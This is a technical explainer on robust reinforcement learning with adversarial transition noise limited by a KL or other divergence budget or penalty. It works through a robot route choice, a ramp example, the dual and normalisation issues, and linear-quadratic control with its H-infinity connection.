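# Worst-case transition noise in reinforcement learning: adversaries limited by a divergence budget or penalty

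## Policies, environment noise and the adversary

Reinforcement learning trains a decision rule by trial and error. A program acts, usually in a simulator, collects numerical rewards, and adjusts its rule to increase their total. The resulting rule suits the simulator's friction and its chance that a wheel slips, but both will differ slightly on the real machine. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) describes how such small deviations can accumulate into catastrophic failures.

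A policy can be trained against an imagined adversary that picks the randomness of the environment to make the policy do as badly as possible. The adversary needs a limit, and much of the theory concerns how to set one. A good deal of the mathematics comes from operations research and economics in the early 2000s.

### A robot with two routes

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it with a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a transition distribution p(s′|s,a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action.

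For example, a delivery robot can travel from its dock to its destination through a tiled hall, which takes one step, or a carpeted corridor, which takes two. Arrival earns a reward of 10 and everything else earns 0. In the simulator, the robot falls 5% of the time on the tiles, which ends the job, and never falls on the carpet. These simulated probabilities are the nominal dynamics, p.

A policy, π, is a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later: with γ = 0.9, a reward one step further off counts for 90% as much. The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward that a policy collects on average from state s onward. For the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

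V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′|s,a) · [ r(s,a,s′) + γ·V(s′) ], with the sum over next states s′.

In words, the value of a state is the value of its best action, and the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Because γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. A computer can approximate it by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, since each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

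For the robot, the tiles are worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The carpet is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because its reward comes one step later. The best policy therefore takes the tiles, and the dock has value 9.5.

Now suppose that a cleaner has just mopped, and the true chance of slipping is 20%. The tiles are then worth 8, and the carpet is still worth 9. The carpet becomes the better choice once the chance of slipping passes 10%, but the figure of 9.5 doesn't show this because the Bellman equation takes p as given. Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* is motivated by the same difficulty, that optimal solutions are very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and estimates of those probabilities are far from accurate in many practical problems.

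### Noise in the next state

"Noise" here means randomness in the next state. A designer may describe it physically, as a gust of wind or a random shove at the wheels. The state, the action and the probability of each shove together determine the probability of each next state. Choosing the shove probabilities therefore amounts to choosing a transition distribution, written q to distinguish it from the nominal p.

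In economics, *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) studies a system that drifts in continuous time under random shocks. The adversary adds a push to the drift and incurs a penalty proportional to the square of the push. Adding this push is equivalent to changing the probabilities of the shocks, so the penalty also limits how far those probabilities move. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) groups dynamics attacks on the same principle, that disturbing any element of the transition results in a different next state.

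Corrupted observations differ from transition noise because they don't change the environment itself. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the adversary shows the agent a false state, and the agent acts on it. Corrupted rewards change the number the agent receives but not the physical outcome. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a set of test environments, separates both kinds of corruption from disturbances of the dynamics. Action noise is closer to transition noise because it changes the next state, though only in ways that some action could have produced. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) let an adversary's action replace the chosen one with some probability, or add a perturbation to it, and they relate both to abrupt forces on a robot.

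### Planning for the worst case

A robust policy solves a max-min problem:

max over π of min over q in U of R(π, q)

R(π, q) is the expected discounted return of policy π when transitions follow q, and the uncertainty set U contains every transition distribution the adversary may choose. The designer chooses a policy first, and the adversary then chooses the q in U that minimizes the policy's expected return. This minimum is the policy's robust value. The policy's expected return is at least this value if the true dynamics lie in U, but there is no such guarantee if they lie outside it.

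Modelling an adversary does not require believing that the environment is hostile. Grand-Clément notes that the adversary is also commonly called "Nature", and a robust policy can be learned from ordinary data. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), standard reinforcement learning seeks the best policy for the one process that produced the samples, whereas robust reinforcement learning uses the same samples to optimise the worst case over a set of processes around it.

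How useful the max-min objective is depends on U. If U contains every possible distribution, the adversary makes the robot fall with certainty on both the tiles and the carpet. Both routes, and any mixture of them, are then worth 0, so the objective cannot rank them. Kim and Sreenath describe the same dilemma, in which a policy trained for all possible models is overly pessimistic, while one trained only for the nominal model is fragile.

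A simple way to shrink U is to let each transition probability differ from its estimate by at most a fixed amount. Nilim and El Ghaoui argue that such intervals may represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies, so they measure distance by KL divergence instead.

### Measuring the distance

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p is the average, under q, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

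KL(q‖p) = Σ q(s′) · log( q(s′) / p(s′) )

KL(q‖p) is zero when q and p are equal and positive otherwise. If p is a fair coin and q is a coin that lands tails three times in four, then, using natural logarithms, KL(q‖p) = 0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131. Swapping the coins gives 0.144, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and the order of the arguments has to be stated.

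The same two-outcome formula applies to the tiles. Raising the chance of a slip from 5% to 6% requires a divergence of about 0.001. Raising it to 10%, where the carpet becomes as good a choice as the tiles, requires 0.021, about twenty times as much for five times the change. The divergence is close to zero for small departures from p and grows quickly for larger ones. In the two-outcome case that *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) analyses, making an outcome of nominal probability x certain requires a divergence of log(1/x), the most that raising its probability can require. For the robot's slip, this is log 20, or about 3.0. An adversary with a budget that large can make the robot fall every time it takes the tiles.

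KL divergence multiplied by the number of observations also gives the average log-evidence for q over p when q is true. After 100 crossings of a floor that really slips 10% of the time, the evidence would typically favor 10% over the nominal 5% by about eight to one, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Hansen and colleagues use similar reasoning to justify a limit on relative entropy (another name for KL divergence). They argue that the models worth guarding against are those that are hard to distinguish from the nominal one with finite data.

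A KL-limited adversary can make bad outcomes more likely but can never introduce a new one, because any q that gives positive probability to an outcome with zero probability under p has infinite divergence. The carpet is perfectly safe in the simulator, so it stays safe against every such adversary, however loose the limit. Whether that is sensible depends on whether the simulator left something out. Nilim and El Ghaoui also consider the divergence with its arguments reversed, which allows outcomes that never appeared in the data.

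### A budget or a price

Two ways of limiting the adversary recur throughout the field. A budget, δ, is a hard upper limit:

max over π of min over q of R(π, q), subject to KL(q‖p) ≤ δ

A penalty leaves the adversary free to choose any q but adds a charge to the quantity that the adversary is trying to make small:

max over π of min over q of [ R(π, q) + λ·KL(q‖p) ]

With a budget of 0.05, the adversary can raise the robot's chance of slipping to at most 13.2%. The tiles are then worth 8.68, less than the carpet, so the robust policy takes the carpet. With a budget of 0.01, the adversary can raise the chance only to about 8.4%, and the tiles are still worth more than the carpet.

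When a task runs over many steps, the limit on the adversary must also specify how divergence is counted across them. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) follows a common arrangement and gives the adversary a separate budget δ at every state and action. Hansen and colleagues instead set one budget for the total discounted divergence over the whole future, so the adversary can use less at some steps and more at others. The same δ therefore means different things in the two set-ups. In the penalty form, *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) gives an objective that penalizes divergence at every step and discounts the penalties along with the task's costs.

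The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable result changes as a constraint is relaxed. On the tiles, at a budget of 0.05, the multiplier is about 9.4, so giving the adversary another 0.001 of divergence would lower the robot's guaranteed return by about 0.0094. At the smaller budget of 0.01, the multiplier is about 18, because the first small amounts of divergence do the most damage per unit. A large λ therefore goes with a small budget and a weak adversary. As λ grows without bound, the objective approaches the ordinary expected one. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) gives this limit for the economists' version.

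For a fixed policy the two forms pick out the same adversary. Charge λ = 9.4 on the tiles, and the adversary again settles on a 13.2% chance of a slip. Hansen and colleagues give the conversion between the two optimal values. Write K(δ) for the value under a budget and W(λ) for the value under a penalty:

W(λ) = min over δ of [ K(δ) + λδ ]  
K(δ) = max over λ of [ W(λ) − λδ ]

The budget and penalty forms often lead to the same policy, but not always. In *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026), a paper on investment, an investor with a divergence budget and one with a penalty hold the same portfolio when the penalty coefficient equals the budget's multiplier, at least over the range of budgets where the investor still trades. The robot's choice cannot vary smoothly as a portfolio can, because it has only two routes. At λ = 9.4, the penalised score of the tiles is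 8.68 plus a penalty term of 9.4 × 0.05, or 9.15. The carpet scores 9, with no penalty term, because the adversary cannot affect it. The penalty form therefore selects the tiles, while the budget form selected the carpet, and λ has to fall to about 7.3 before the two agree. They differ because the penalised score includes the adversary's penalty term, which is not part of the robot's reward. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* makes the general point that the two kinds of preference can be indistinguishable in observed behaviour and still rank alternatives differently.

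### The eight cases

The simplest case is a single uncertain transition, where a short calculation gives the exact worst-case distribution and shows why its probabilities need rescaling to sum to one. The same calculation extends to continuous states in a linear system with Gaussian noise, where the adversary's choice looks much more like a force. Robust Markov decision processes set a budget at every state, which makes long sequences of decisions tractable if the adversary chooses separately at each state (an assumption called rectangularity). Learning from samples, where p is no longer known, shows what data a fixed penalty and a fixed budget each require.

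The remaining four cases concern methods for problems with too many states to list. Some researchers train a second network as the adversary, alongside the robot's controller. EWoK and RAPO (Kim and Sreenath's method) reweight the outcomes that a simulator produces so that bad ones count for more. Other methods add a cost limit that the policy must respect even under the worst dynamics, so the adversary threatens safety as well as return. The last case has no trained adversary and concerns how much robustness a policy gains just from acting at random some of the time. This is a useful check on how much of the benefit comes from the adversary.

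## One uncertain transition, worked by hand

Suppose the delivery robot has to climb a ramp. In the simulator, it reaches the top 70% of the time, stalls 20% and falls off 10%. Reaching the top is worth 10, stalling is worth 5 because someone has to restart the robot, and falling is worth 0. The values are V = (10, 5, 0), which already include any immediate reward and discounting, and the simulator's probabilities are p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The nominal expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.

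The robot has no choice of action on the ramp, so only the adversary makes a decision. It picks three probabilities, q, to make the expected value as low as its limit allows. A robust planning algorithm solves this small problem for every state and action each time it updates its value estimates.

### Two constraints, two multipliers

With a budget δ, the adversary's problem is:

minimise Σ q(s′)·V(s′), subject to KL(q‖p) ≤ δ and Σ q(s′) = 1

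Each constraint gets its own multiplier. The multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, is the price of divergence. The multiplier μ, which can have either sign, is the price of probability itself. Together they give the Lagrangian, a single expression that combines the objective with both constraints:

L(q, λ, μ) = Σ q·V + λ·[ Σ q·log(q/p) − δ ] − μ·[ Σ q − 1 ]

Probabilities also have to be non-negative, but that needs no multiplier here because the solution turns out to be positive anyway.

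At the minimum, a small change in the probability of any one outcome leaves L unchanged. The derivative of q·log(q/p) is log(q/p) + 1, so for each next state s′:

V(s′) + λ·[ log( q(s′)/p(s′) ) + 1 ] − μ = 0

Solving for q gives:

q(s′) = p(s′) · exp(−V(s′)/λ) · exp(μ/λ − 1)

The last factor is the same for every outcome, and the sum-to-one condition determines it. It must equal 1/Z, where Z = Σ p(s′)·exp(−V(s′)/λ), and therefore:

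q(s′) = p(s′)·exp(−V(s′)/λ) / Z

This operation, called exponential tilting, shrinks each nominal probability by a factor that depends on how good the outcome is, then divides by the normalising constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one. The second derivative of L with respect to q(s′) is λ/q(s′), which is positive, so the solution is a minimum.

Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive the same result for a cost that the adversary tries to raise, so the sign in the exponent is reversed. They optimise over the ratio q/p instead of q, so the condition that q sums to one becomes the condition that the ratio averages one under p. Their proof also covers continuous distributions, where Z is an integral.

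### The ramp at λ = 5

With a price of 5 per unit of divergence, the calculation fits in a small table.

| Outcome | V | p | exp(−V/5) | p·exp(−V/5) | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10 | 0.7 | 0.135 | 0.095 | 0.353 |
| Stall | 5 | 0.2 | 0.368 | 0.074 | 0.274 |
| Fall | 0 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.373 |
| Total | | 1.0 | | 0.268 | 1.000 |

The robot now falls 37% of the time instead of 10%, and the expected value drops from 8 to 4.90. The divergence KL(q‖p) is 0.335. With a penalty coefficient of 5, this adds 1.68 to the adversary's objective, giving a penalised value of 6.58.

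There is a shorter route to the last number. The solution satisfies log(q/p) = −V/λ − log Z, so λ·KL(q‖p) = −Σ q·V − λ·log Z. Adding this to the expected value cancels the expected value and leaves:

min over q of [ Σ q·V + λ·KL(q‖p) ] = −λ·log Z

On the ramp, Z = 0.268, so the penalised value is −5 × log 0.268 = 6.58. Because Z is an average under the nominal dynamics, a program can compute this value without constructing q. This is convenient when the only data come from the nominal simulator.

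The same algebra confirms that no other distribution does better for the adversary. Write q* for the tilted distribution. For any q that sums to one:

Σ q·V + λ·KL(q‖p) = −λ·log Z + λ·KL(q‖q*)

The last term is zero when q = q* and positive otherwise. For example, an adversary that left the ramp's probabilities unchanged would score 8, which is 1.42 worse for the adversary than the 6.58 it gets with q*.

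The adversary makes an outcome more likely exactly when its value V is below the penalised value, because exp(−V/λ) exceeds Z only when V is below −λ·log Z. Stalling is worth 5, which is less than the penalised value of 6.58, so it becomes more likely even though it isn't the worst outcome. At λ = 2 the penalised value drops to 4.22, and stalling becomes less likely than in the simulator as the adversary moves probability from both better outcomes to the fall.

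Economists would call −λ·log Z a certainty equivalent, the sure payment that a person would accept in place of a gamble. Someone who trusts the simulator completely but has the risk-averse utility function −exp(−x/5) would be indifferent between the ramp and a guaranteed 6.58. A KL adversary with a fixed penalty coefficient and this form of risk aversion therefore give the same number, although the reasons for caution differ.

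### From a budget to a multiplier

If the designer sets a budget instead of a price, λ is unknown and has to come out of the calculation. For any trial λ, the minimum of the Lagrangian over distributions is −λ·log Z − λδ. This can't exceed the true worst-case value. Any q within the budget has KL(q‖p) − δ ≤ 0, so the added term can only lower the objective. The best such lower bound is the dual of the budget problem:

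min over q with KL(q‖p) ≤ δ of Σ q·V = max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −λ·log Z − λδ ]

Hu and Hong prove that the two sides are equal under a condition on the tails of the distribution, which always holds when the number of outcomes is finite. We can therefore search over one number instead of a set of distributions.

The slope of the bracket with respect to λ is KL(q‖p) − δ, where q is the distribution tilted at that λ, so the maximum is where the adversary uses exactly its budget. Because the divergence falls steadily as λ rises, bisection can find this point. Each step computes the divergence at the midpoint of the range, compares it with δ, and discards the half that cannot contain the answer.

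With a budget of 0.1 on the ramp, the divergence is over budget at λ = 5, where it is 0.335, and under budget at λ = 10, where it is 0.072. The midpoint, 7.5, gives 0.137, so the right λ is between 7.5 and 10. The next midpoint, 8.75, gives 0.097, just under the budget. The search converges to λ ≈ 8.62, where the expected value is 6.39, which is the ramp's robust value.

Bisection also needs an upper limit for its search range. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest possible return divided by the budget, which on the ramp would be 10/0.1 = 100. Fourteen halvings narrow that range to less than 0.01, and each requires one pass through the outcomes. Nilim and El Ghaoui use bisection in the same way and find that robust planning takes only a logarithmic factor more computation than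 ordinary planning.

A moderately wrong λ causes little error. At λ = 10 the dual expression is 7.36 − 1 = 6.36, only 0.02 below the correct answer, because the curve is flat near its maximum. At λ = 5 it is 6.08. Both errors are on the cautious side because the dual expression is a lower bound.

### A very high price and a very low one

The table below repeats the calculation for several prices.

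| λ | q (top, stall, fall) | Expected value under q | KL(q‖p) | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.686, 0.206, 0.108 | 7.89 | 0.0006 | 7.94 |
| 10 | 0.538, 0.253, 0.209 | 6.64 | 0.072 | 7.36 |
| 5 | 0.353, 0.274, 0.373 | 4.90 | 0.335 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 0.039, 0.136, 0.826 | 1.07 | 1.58 | 4.22 |
| 1 | 0.000, 0.013, 0.986 | 0.07 | 2.22 | 2.29 |

As λ grows, q approaches p and the penalised value approaches the nominal 8. For large λ the shortfall is close to the variance of V divided by 2λ, so a weak KL adversary has about the same effect as a small variance penalty. The variance on the ramp is 11, so at λ = 100 this approximation gives 8 − 0.055, or 7.945, against an exact value of 7.944.

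As λ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the fall and the penalised value approaches 0. The divergence approaches log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30, so a budget of that size is enough to make the fall certain, and a larger one has no further effect. Hu and Hong show that the multiplier becomes zero at exactly this threshold, which is the logarithm of one over the worst outcome's nominal probability.

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* extends the threshold to a whole decision problem. Once δ reaches log(1/x), where x is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model, the best policy is the one whose worst possible path has the highest return. The nominal probabilities then matter only in determining which transitions are possible. This criterion is rather extreme, and a single very rare transition raises the threshold at which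 it applies. If x is one in a million, the threshold is about 13.8.

Below the threshold, every outcome keeps some probability, so Kim and Sreenath call the result a "soft minimum". They warn against the cruder method of taking the lowest value in a batch of m simulated outcomes, because that corresponds to a divergence of log m, which usually exceeds the budget.

With three outcomes Z is always finite, but with continuous noise the integral can diverge. Hu and Hong prove that if the cost has a heavy tail under the nominal distribution, meaning that extreme costs are too common for the exponential average to exist at any λ, the worst-case expected cost is infinite no matter how small the budget. They consider this a limitation in finance, where heavy tails are common. In reinforcement learning, bounded rewards and a discount factor below one keep V bounded, so the problem does not arise.

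### Without the sum-to-one condition

The penalty form removes the hard limit on divergence, but q must still be a probability distribution. Both the budget and penalty forms, which He and colleagues present side by side, take the minimum over probability distributions.

To see what the condition contributes, drop it and repeat the derivation at λ = 5. The term with μ disappears, the derivative becomes V + λ·[ log(q/p) + 1 ] = 0, and the solution is:

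q(s′) = p(s′)·exp(−V(s′)/λ) / e

The weights for top, stall and fall are now 0.035, 0.027 and 0.037, which sum to Z/e, or about 0.099. The objective is −λ·Z/e = −0.49, even though the worst outcome on the ramp, a fall, is worth 0. Neither a probability-weighted average of 10, 5 and 0 nor a true KL penalty can be negative.

Both terms of the objective are wrong. The weighted sum of values is only 0.48, because the adversary has dropped nine-tenths of the probability. The expression Σ q·log(q/p), which cannot be negative for a true distribution, is −0.195. Multiplied by λ, it subtracts 0.98 from the objective instead of adding a penalty, so the adversary in effect benefits from leaving the nominal dynamics.

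In the correct solution, μ = λ·(1 − log Z) = 11.58, which shows why the adversary removes probability when it can. Cutting the total probability by 0.01 would lower the objective by about 0.116, more than any further shift between outcomes would. Removing probability is impossible on a real ramp, because the robot has to end up somewhere. Weights that total 0.099 don't describe an environment, and a designer couldn't build a simulator that follows them.

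A different formula for the divergence fixes part of this problem. The expression Σ [ q·log(q/p) − q + p ] equals KL divergence when q sums to one and is never negative when q doesn't. With this penalty and no requirement that q sum to one, the weights are p·exp(−V/λ), which total 0.268, and the objective is λ·(1 − Z) = 3.66. That is a possible value for the ramp, but it is still far below the correct 6.58, and 73% of the probability is missing.

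Another symptom appears if we add 10 to every value, giving V = (20, 15, 10). This should not change which dynamics are worst, because the differences between outcomes are the same. With normalisation, Z shrinks by the same factor as the tilted weights, so q stays the same and the penalised value rises by exactly 10, to 16.58. Without normalisation, under the original formula, the total weight falls to 0.013 and the objective is −0.07, although every outcome is now worth at least 10.

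Subtracting 20 gives V = (−10, −15, −20), as might happen in a task where every reward is negative. The total weight is then 5.39 and the objective is −26.9, again below the worst outcome. The weights total one, and so form a distribution, only when the constant subtracted is 11.58. This is the value of the normalising multiplier μ, which has to be recalculated whenever V or λ changes.

Weights that total more than one can also stop value iteration from converging, because it needs errors to shrink at each pass, a property called contraction. Suppose two guesses of V differ by at most ε at every state. Their averages under any one distribution also differ by at most ε, so the adversary's two minimum values do too, and discounting reduces the difference to at most γε. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024), in *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online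 Data*, rely on this contraction for the penalty form. If the weights total m instead of one, a small error common to all states is multiplied by γm. With γ = 0.9, such errors grow once m exceeds about 1.11.

A robot that is parked in one state and pays a cost of 1 at every step shows how badly this can end. Only one next state is possible, so a KL adversary can change nothing, and with γ = 0.9 the value is −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. The normalised update at λ = 5 is V ← −1 + 0.9·V, which converges to −10 from any starting guess. The unnormalised update is:

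V ← −1 − 0.9 × 5 × exp(−V/5 − 1)

Starting from 0, the iteration falls below −10 on the eleventh pass and is below −20,000 by the fourteenth. More passes can't make it converge, because no value of V satisfies the unnormalised equation.

### Other divergences keep μ in view

KL divergence belongs to a family. For a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0, the φ-divergence of q from p is:

D(q‖p) = Σ p(s′) · φ( q(s′)/p(s′) )

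He and colleagues treat three members. KL divergence has φ(t) = t·log t, total variation has φ(t) = ½|t − 1|, and the chi-square divergence has φ(t) = (t − 1)². Where φ is smooth and q is positive, the condition for the worst case is V + λ·φ′(q/p) − μ = 0, and the penalised value is:

max over μ of [ μ − λ·Σ p·φ*( (μ − V)/λ ) ]

Here φ* is the convex conjugate of φ, φ*(y) = max over t ≥ 0 of [ t·y − φ(t) ]. The budget version of the formula subtracts λδ and also maximises over λ. Panaganti and colleagues use the penalised formula inside the Bellman equation, with μ as an explicit extra variable.

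For KL divergence, φ*(y) = exp(y − 1), and the maximum over μ has an exact solution, μ = λ·(1 − log Z). Substituting it back gives −λ·log Z. The KL derivation therefore also needs the second multiplier, but the substitution eliminates it from the final formula.

In the formula above, μ has an economic meaning. It is the sure amount in the "optimized certainty equivalent", which Ben-Tal and Teboulle (2007) study in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures* and connect to φ-divergences by duality. A person takes this sure amount out of an uncertain payoff and values the remainder with a utility function.

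The chi-square case is simple enough to do by hand. Since φ′(t) = 2(t − 1), the condition for the worst case gives:

q(s′) = p(s′) · [ 1 + (μ − V(s′))/(2λ) ]

These probabilities sum to one only if μ equals the nominal mean of V, which is 8 on the ramp. With λ = 10, the three factors are 0.9, 1.15 and 1.4, so q = (0.63, 0.23, 0.14). The expected value is 7.45, the divergence is 0.0275 and the penalised value is 7.725. Setting μ to zero gives weights of 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, which sum to only 0.6, so omitting normalisation fails with this divergence as well as with KL.

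The simple formula for μ holds only while every factor is non-negative. When λ falls below 1, the factor for reaching the top would become negative, so the adversary sets that probability to zero and μ must change to compensate. At λ = 0.5, μ is 5.67 and q = (0, 0.33, 0.67). An adversary with a chi-square penalty can therefore reduce an outcome's probability to zero, which never happens with a KL penalty for any positive λ.

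Total variation, by contrast, penalizes the amount of probability moved, regardless of how unlikely the destination was. At λ = 6, moving probability from the top to the fall lowers the expected value by 10 per unit and adds a penalty of 6, so the adversary moves all of it. Moving probability from the stall lowers the value by only 5 per unit, which is less than the penalty, so the adversary does not move it. This gives q = (0, 0.2, 0.8), with μ = 3.

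Values of λ and δ can't be compared between divergences, and sometimes can't be compared between papers that use the same divergence. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and Si, 2025) defines chi-square with an extra factor of ½. With that definition, the adversary that chose (0.63, 0.23, 0.14) has a λ of 20 instead of 10, and its divergence is half as large.

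The extra multiplier also adds work in large problems. The right μ depends on the nominal probabilities and the values of the next states, so it generally differs from one state and action to another. The general algorithm of Panaganti and colleagues fits a second function to estimate μ, in addition to the one that estimates values. They note that KL divergence makes this step unnecessary because its worst-case distribution has an explicit formula.

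## A linear system with Gaussian noise

The tilting formula is simplest when the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic, because the worst-case noise is then also Gaussian. Control engineers arrived at this case in 1973 by using an exponential cost, which later work reinterpreted as the effect of an adversary limited by KL divergence.

In one dimension, the next state is:

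x′ = ax + bu + w

Here x might be a cart's distance from its target, and u the correction from its motor. The noise w has mean zero and variance σ². Each step has a cost that grows with x² and u², so the controller now minimises cost and the adversary maximises it. The ordinary version, in which the designer trusts the noise distribution, is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control.

### One step in costs

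Without noise, the cart would land at m = ax + bu. With noise w, the next state is m + w. Suppose the cost from there on is ½P(m + w)², where the positive number P accounts for all later steps. The adversary chooses a noise distribution q to maximise the expected cost minus λ·KL(q‖p).

Exponential tilting multiplies the nominal density by exp(cost/λ), with a plus sign because the adversary wants high costs. The nominal density is proportional to exp(−w²/(2σ²)), so the exponent of the product is:

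−w²/(2σ²) + P(m + w)²/(2λ)

This is still quadratic in w, so the tilted density is still Gaussian as long as the w² term stays negative. Completing the square gives:

mean = Pσ²m / (λ − Pσ²)  
variance = λσ² / (λ − Pσ²)

Take P = σ = 1, m = 3 and λ = 4. Without an adversary, the expected cost is ½(3² + 1) = 5. The adversary moves the mean of the noise from 0 to 1 and raises its variance from 1 to 4/3. The cart now lands around 4 instead of 3, and the expected cost is ½(4² + 4/3) = 8.67. The divergence is 0.523, for which the adversary pays 4 × 0.523 = 2.09, so the penalised cost is 6.58. (The ramp at λ = 5 gave the same figure by coincidence.)

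Nearly all of the increase comes from the push. An adversary that could shift the mean but not the variance would also choose a push of 1, and the penalised cost would be 6.50.

The push is proportional to m, so the cart lands on average at 4/3 of m, just as it would if a and b were both a third larger than the designer believed. Yoon, Ugrinovskii and Petersen, in *On the worst-case disturbance of minimax optimal control*, prove a general result of this kind, that a change in the nominal system's parameters can represent the worst-case system. A designer who guards against bad noise therefore also guards against some errors in the coefficients.

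The change in variance shrinks toward zero as the steps get shorter. If each step has a noise variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the adversary at λ = 4 raises that variance by only 0.25%. In the continuous-time model of Hansen and colleagues, an adversary with finite divergence can alter the drift but not the volatility, so it chooses only a push.

### Where the integral diverges

Both formulas have λ − Pσ² in the denominator. The table shows what happens as λ falls towards Pσ², which is 1 in the example.

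| λ | Mean of noise | Variance | KL(q‖p) | Expected cost under q | Penalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.01 | 0.0005 | 5.10 | 5.05 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.058 | 6.11 | 5.53 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.523 | 8.67 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4.65 | 19 | 9.69 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18.5 | 42 | 14.3 |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11 | 454 | 550 | 50.8 |

The coefficient of w² in the tilted exponent is −½(1/σ² − P/λ), which is negative only when λ > Pσ². If λ ≤ Pσ², the tilted weights do not decay for large w, so their integral is infinite and they cannot be normalised into a probability distribution.

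The penalised cost is also infinite if λ is below Pσ². A large push h adds about ½Ph² to the cost and incurs a penalty of λh²/(2σ²), so for such λ the added cost grows faster than the penalty and the adversary always gains by pushing harder. This can happen because a quadratic cost has no upper limit, whereas on the ramp no outcome was worse than a fall.

With a hard budget, the breakdown does not occur in this one-step problem, because the divergence in the table grows without bound as λ approaches 1, so every finite budget corresponds to some λ above 1. *Minimax LQG Control* (Petersen, 2006) works out a case with m = 0 and a budget of ½. The worst expected cost is 1.57, against a nominal ½, and the multiplier is about 1.47. Because the cart is already on target, the adversary leaves the mean at zero and raises the variance to 3.15. If it could only move the mean, the same budget would allow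 a push of 1, for an expected cost of 1. The push matters more than the extra variance only when the cart is far from its target.

### From an exponential cost to an adversary

Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, minimised the expected value of an exponential of the quadratic cost, exp(cost/λ) in the notation above, under the nominal noise. His problem contains no KL divergence, but the same kind of risk aversion matched the KL adversary on the ramp, so his controller is also the robust controller for a fixed λ.

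Jacobson found the adversary in a different way, by solving two versions of the problem and showing that the controllers match those from two quadratic games. In the noncooperative game, the adversary is a second player who pushes the system to raise the cost, while in the cooperative game the second player helps lower it.

He also showed that the controller remains linear but depends on the size of the noise. In ordinary LQG control, the noise variance affects the cost but not the controller, a property called certainty equivalence. To see how it fails here, let a = b = 1 and let each step cost ½(x² + u²). Working backwards from the end of the task, the number P updates by:

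P ← 1 + P / (1 + P − Pσ²/λ)

The +P in the denominator comes from the controller's ability to move the next state toward zero, and the −Pσ²/λ comes from the adversary's ability to push it away from zero. Over a long task, P approaches a constant, and the best control is u = −kx with k = P − 1. Without an adversary, k is 0.618 whatever the variance. With an adversary at λ = 4, k is 0.758 when σ² = 1 and 0.860 when σ² = 1.5.

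So the robust cart corrects harder. This is more cautious than making smaller movements because it keeps the cart close to the target, where the adversary's pushes do less damage.

A controller rarely sees the exact state, so the next step was to account for noisy measurements. Speyer, Deyst and Jacobson (1974), in *Optimization of stochastic linear systems with additive measurement and process noise*, studied exponential costs with such measurements. Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, then proved that modified versions of certainty equivalence and the separation theorem still hold. The separation theorem lets a designer build the state estimator and the controller separately. The control is still linear, and a version of the Kalman filter, the standard recursive estimator, estimates the state.

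An ordinary Kalman filter uses only the dynamics and the noise, not the control objective. The modified filter in Petersen's formulas also contains the cost weights divided by λ, which push the estimate towards states with higher cost. The formulas add another breakdown condition. A cart with poor sensors needs a larger λ, because the adversary can exploit uncertainty about the present state as well as noise in the next one.

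Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, describe a related decomposition. The decision maker first optimises as if the future were known, then substitutes forecasts for the unknown quantities. Fear of a wrong model changes only the forecasts. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* explains that this separation can be seen when the adversary commits to its whole plan of pushes at the start. In the cart example at λ = 4, the ordinary controller responds to the state with 0.618. The robust controller responds with 0.758, and the extra 0.140 is the ordinary response to the pushes it forecasts.

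### The breakdown value and H-infinity control

In a task with many steps, λ has to exceed Pσ² at every step, and P rises as λ falls. For the long-running cart with σ = 1, P reaches 2 when λ falls to 2, so no controller can keep the penalised cost finite if λ is 2 or less.

H-infinity control gives the same number without using probabilities. It treats the disturbance as an arbitrary signal and seeks a controller that limits the ratio of total cost to total squared disturbance. If the cart's cost is x² + u², the controller u = −x cancels the current state, so the next state is just the latest disturbance and the ratio is exactly 2 for every signal. No controller can guarantee a lower ratio.

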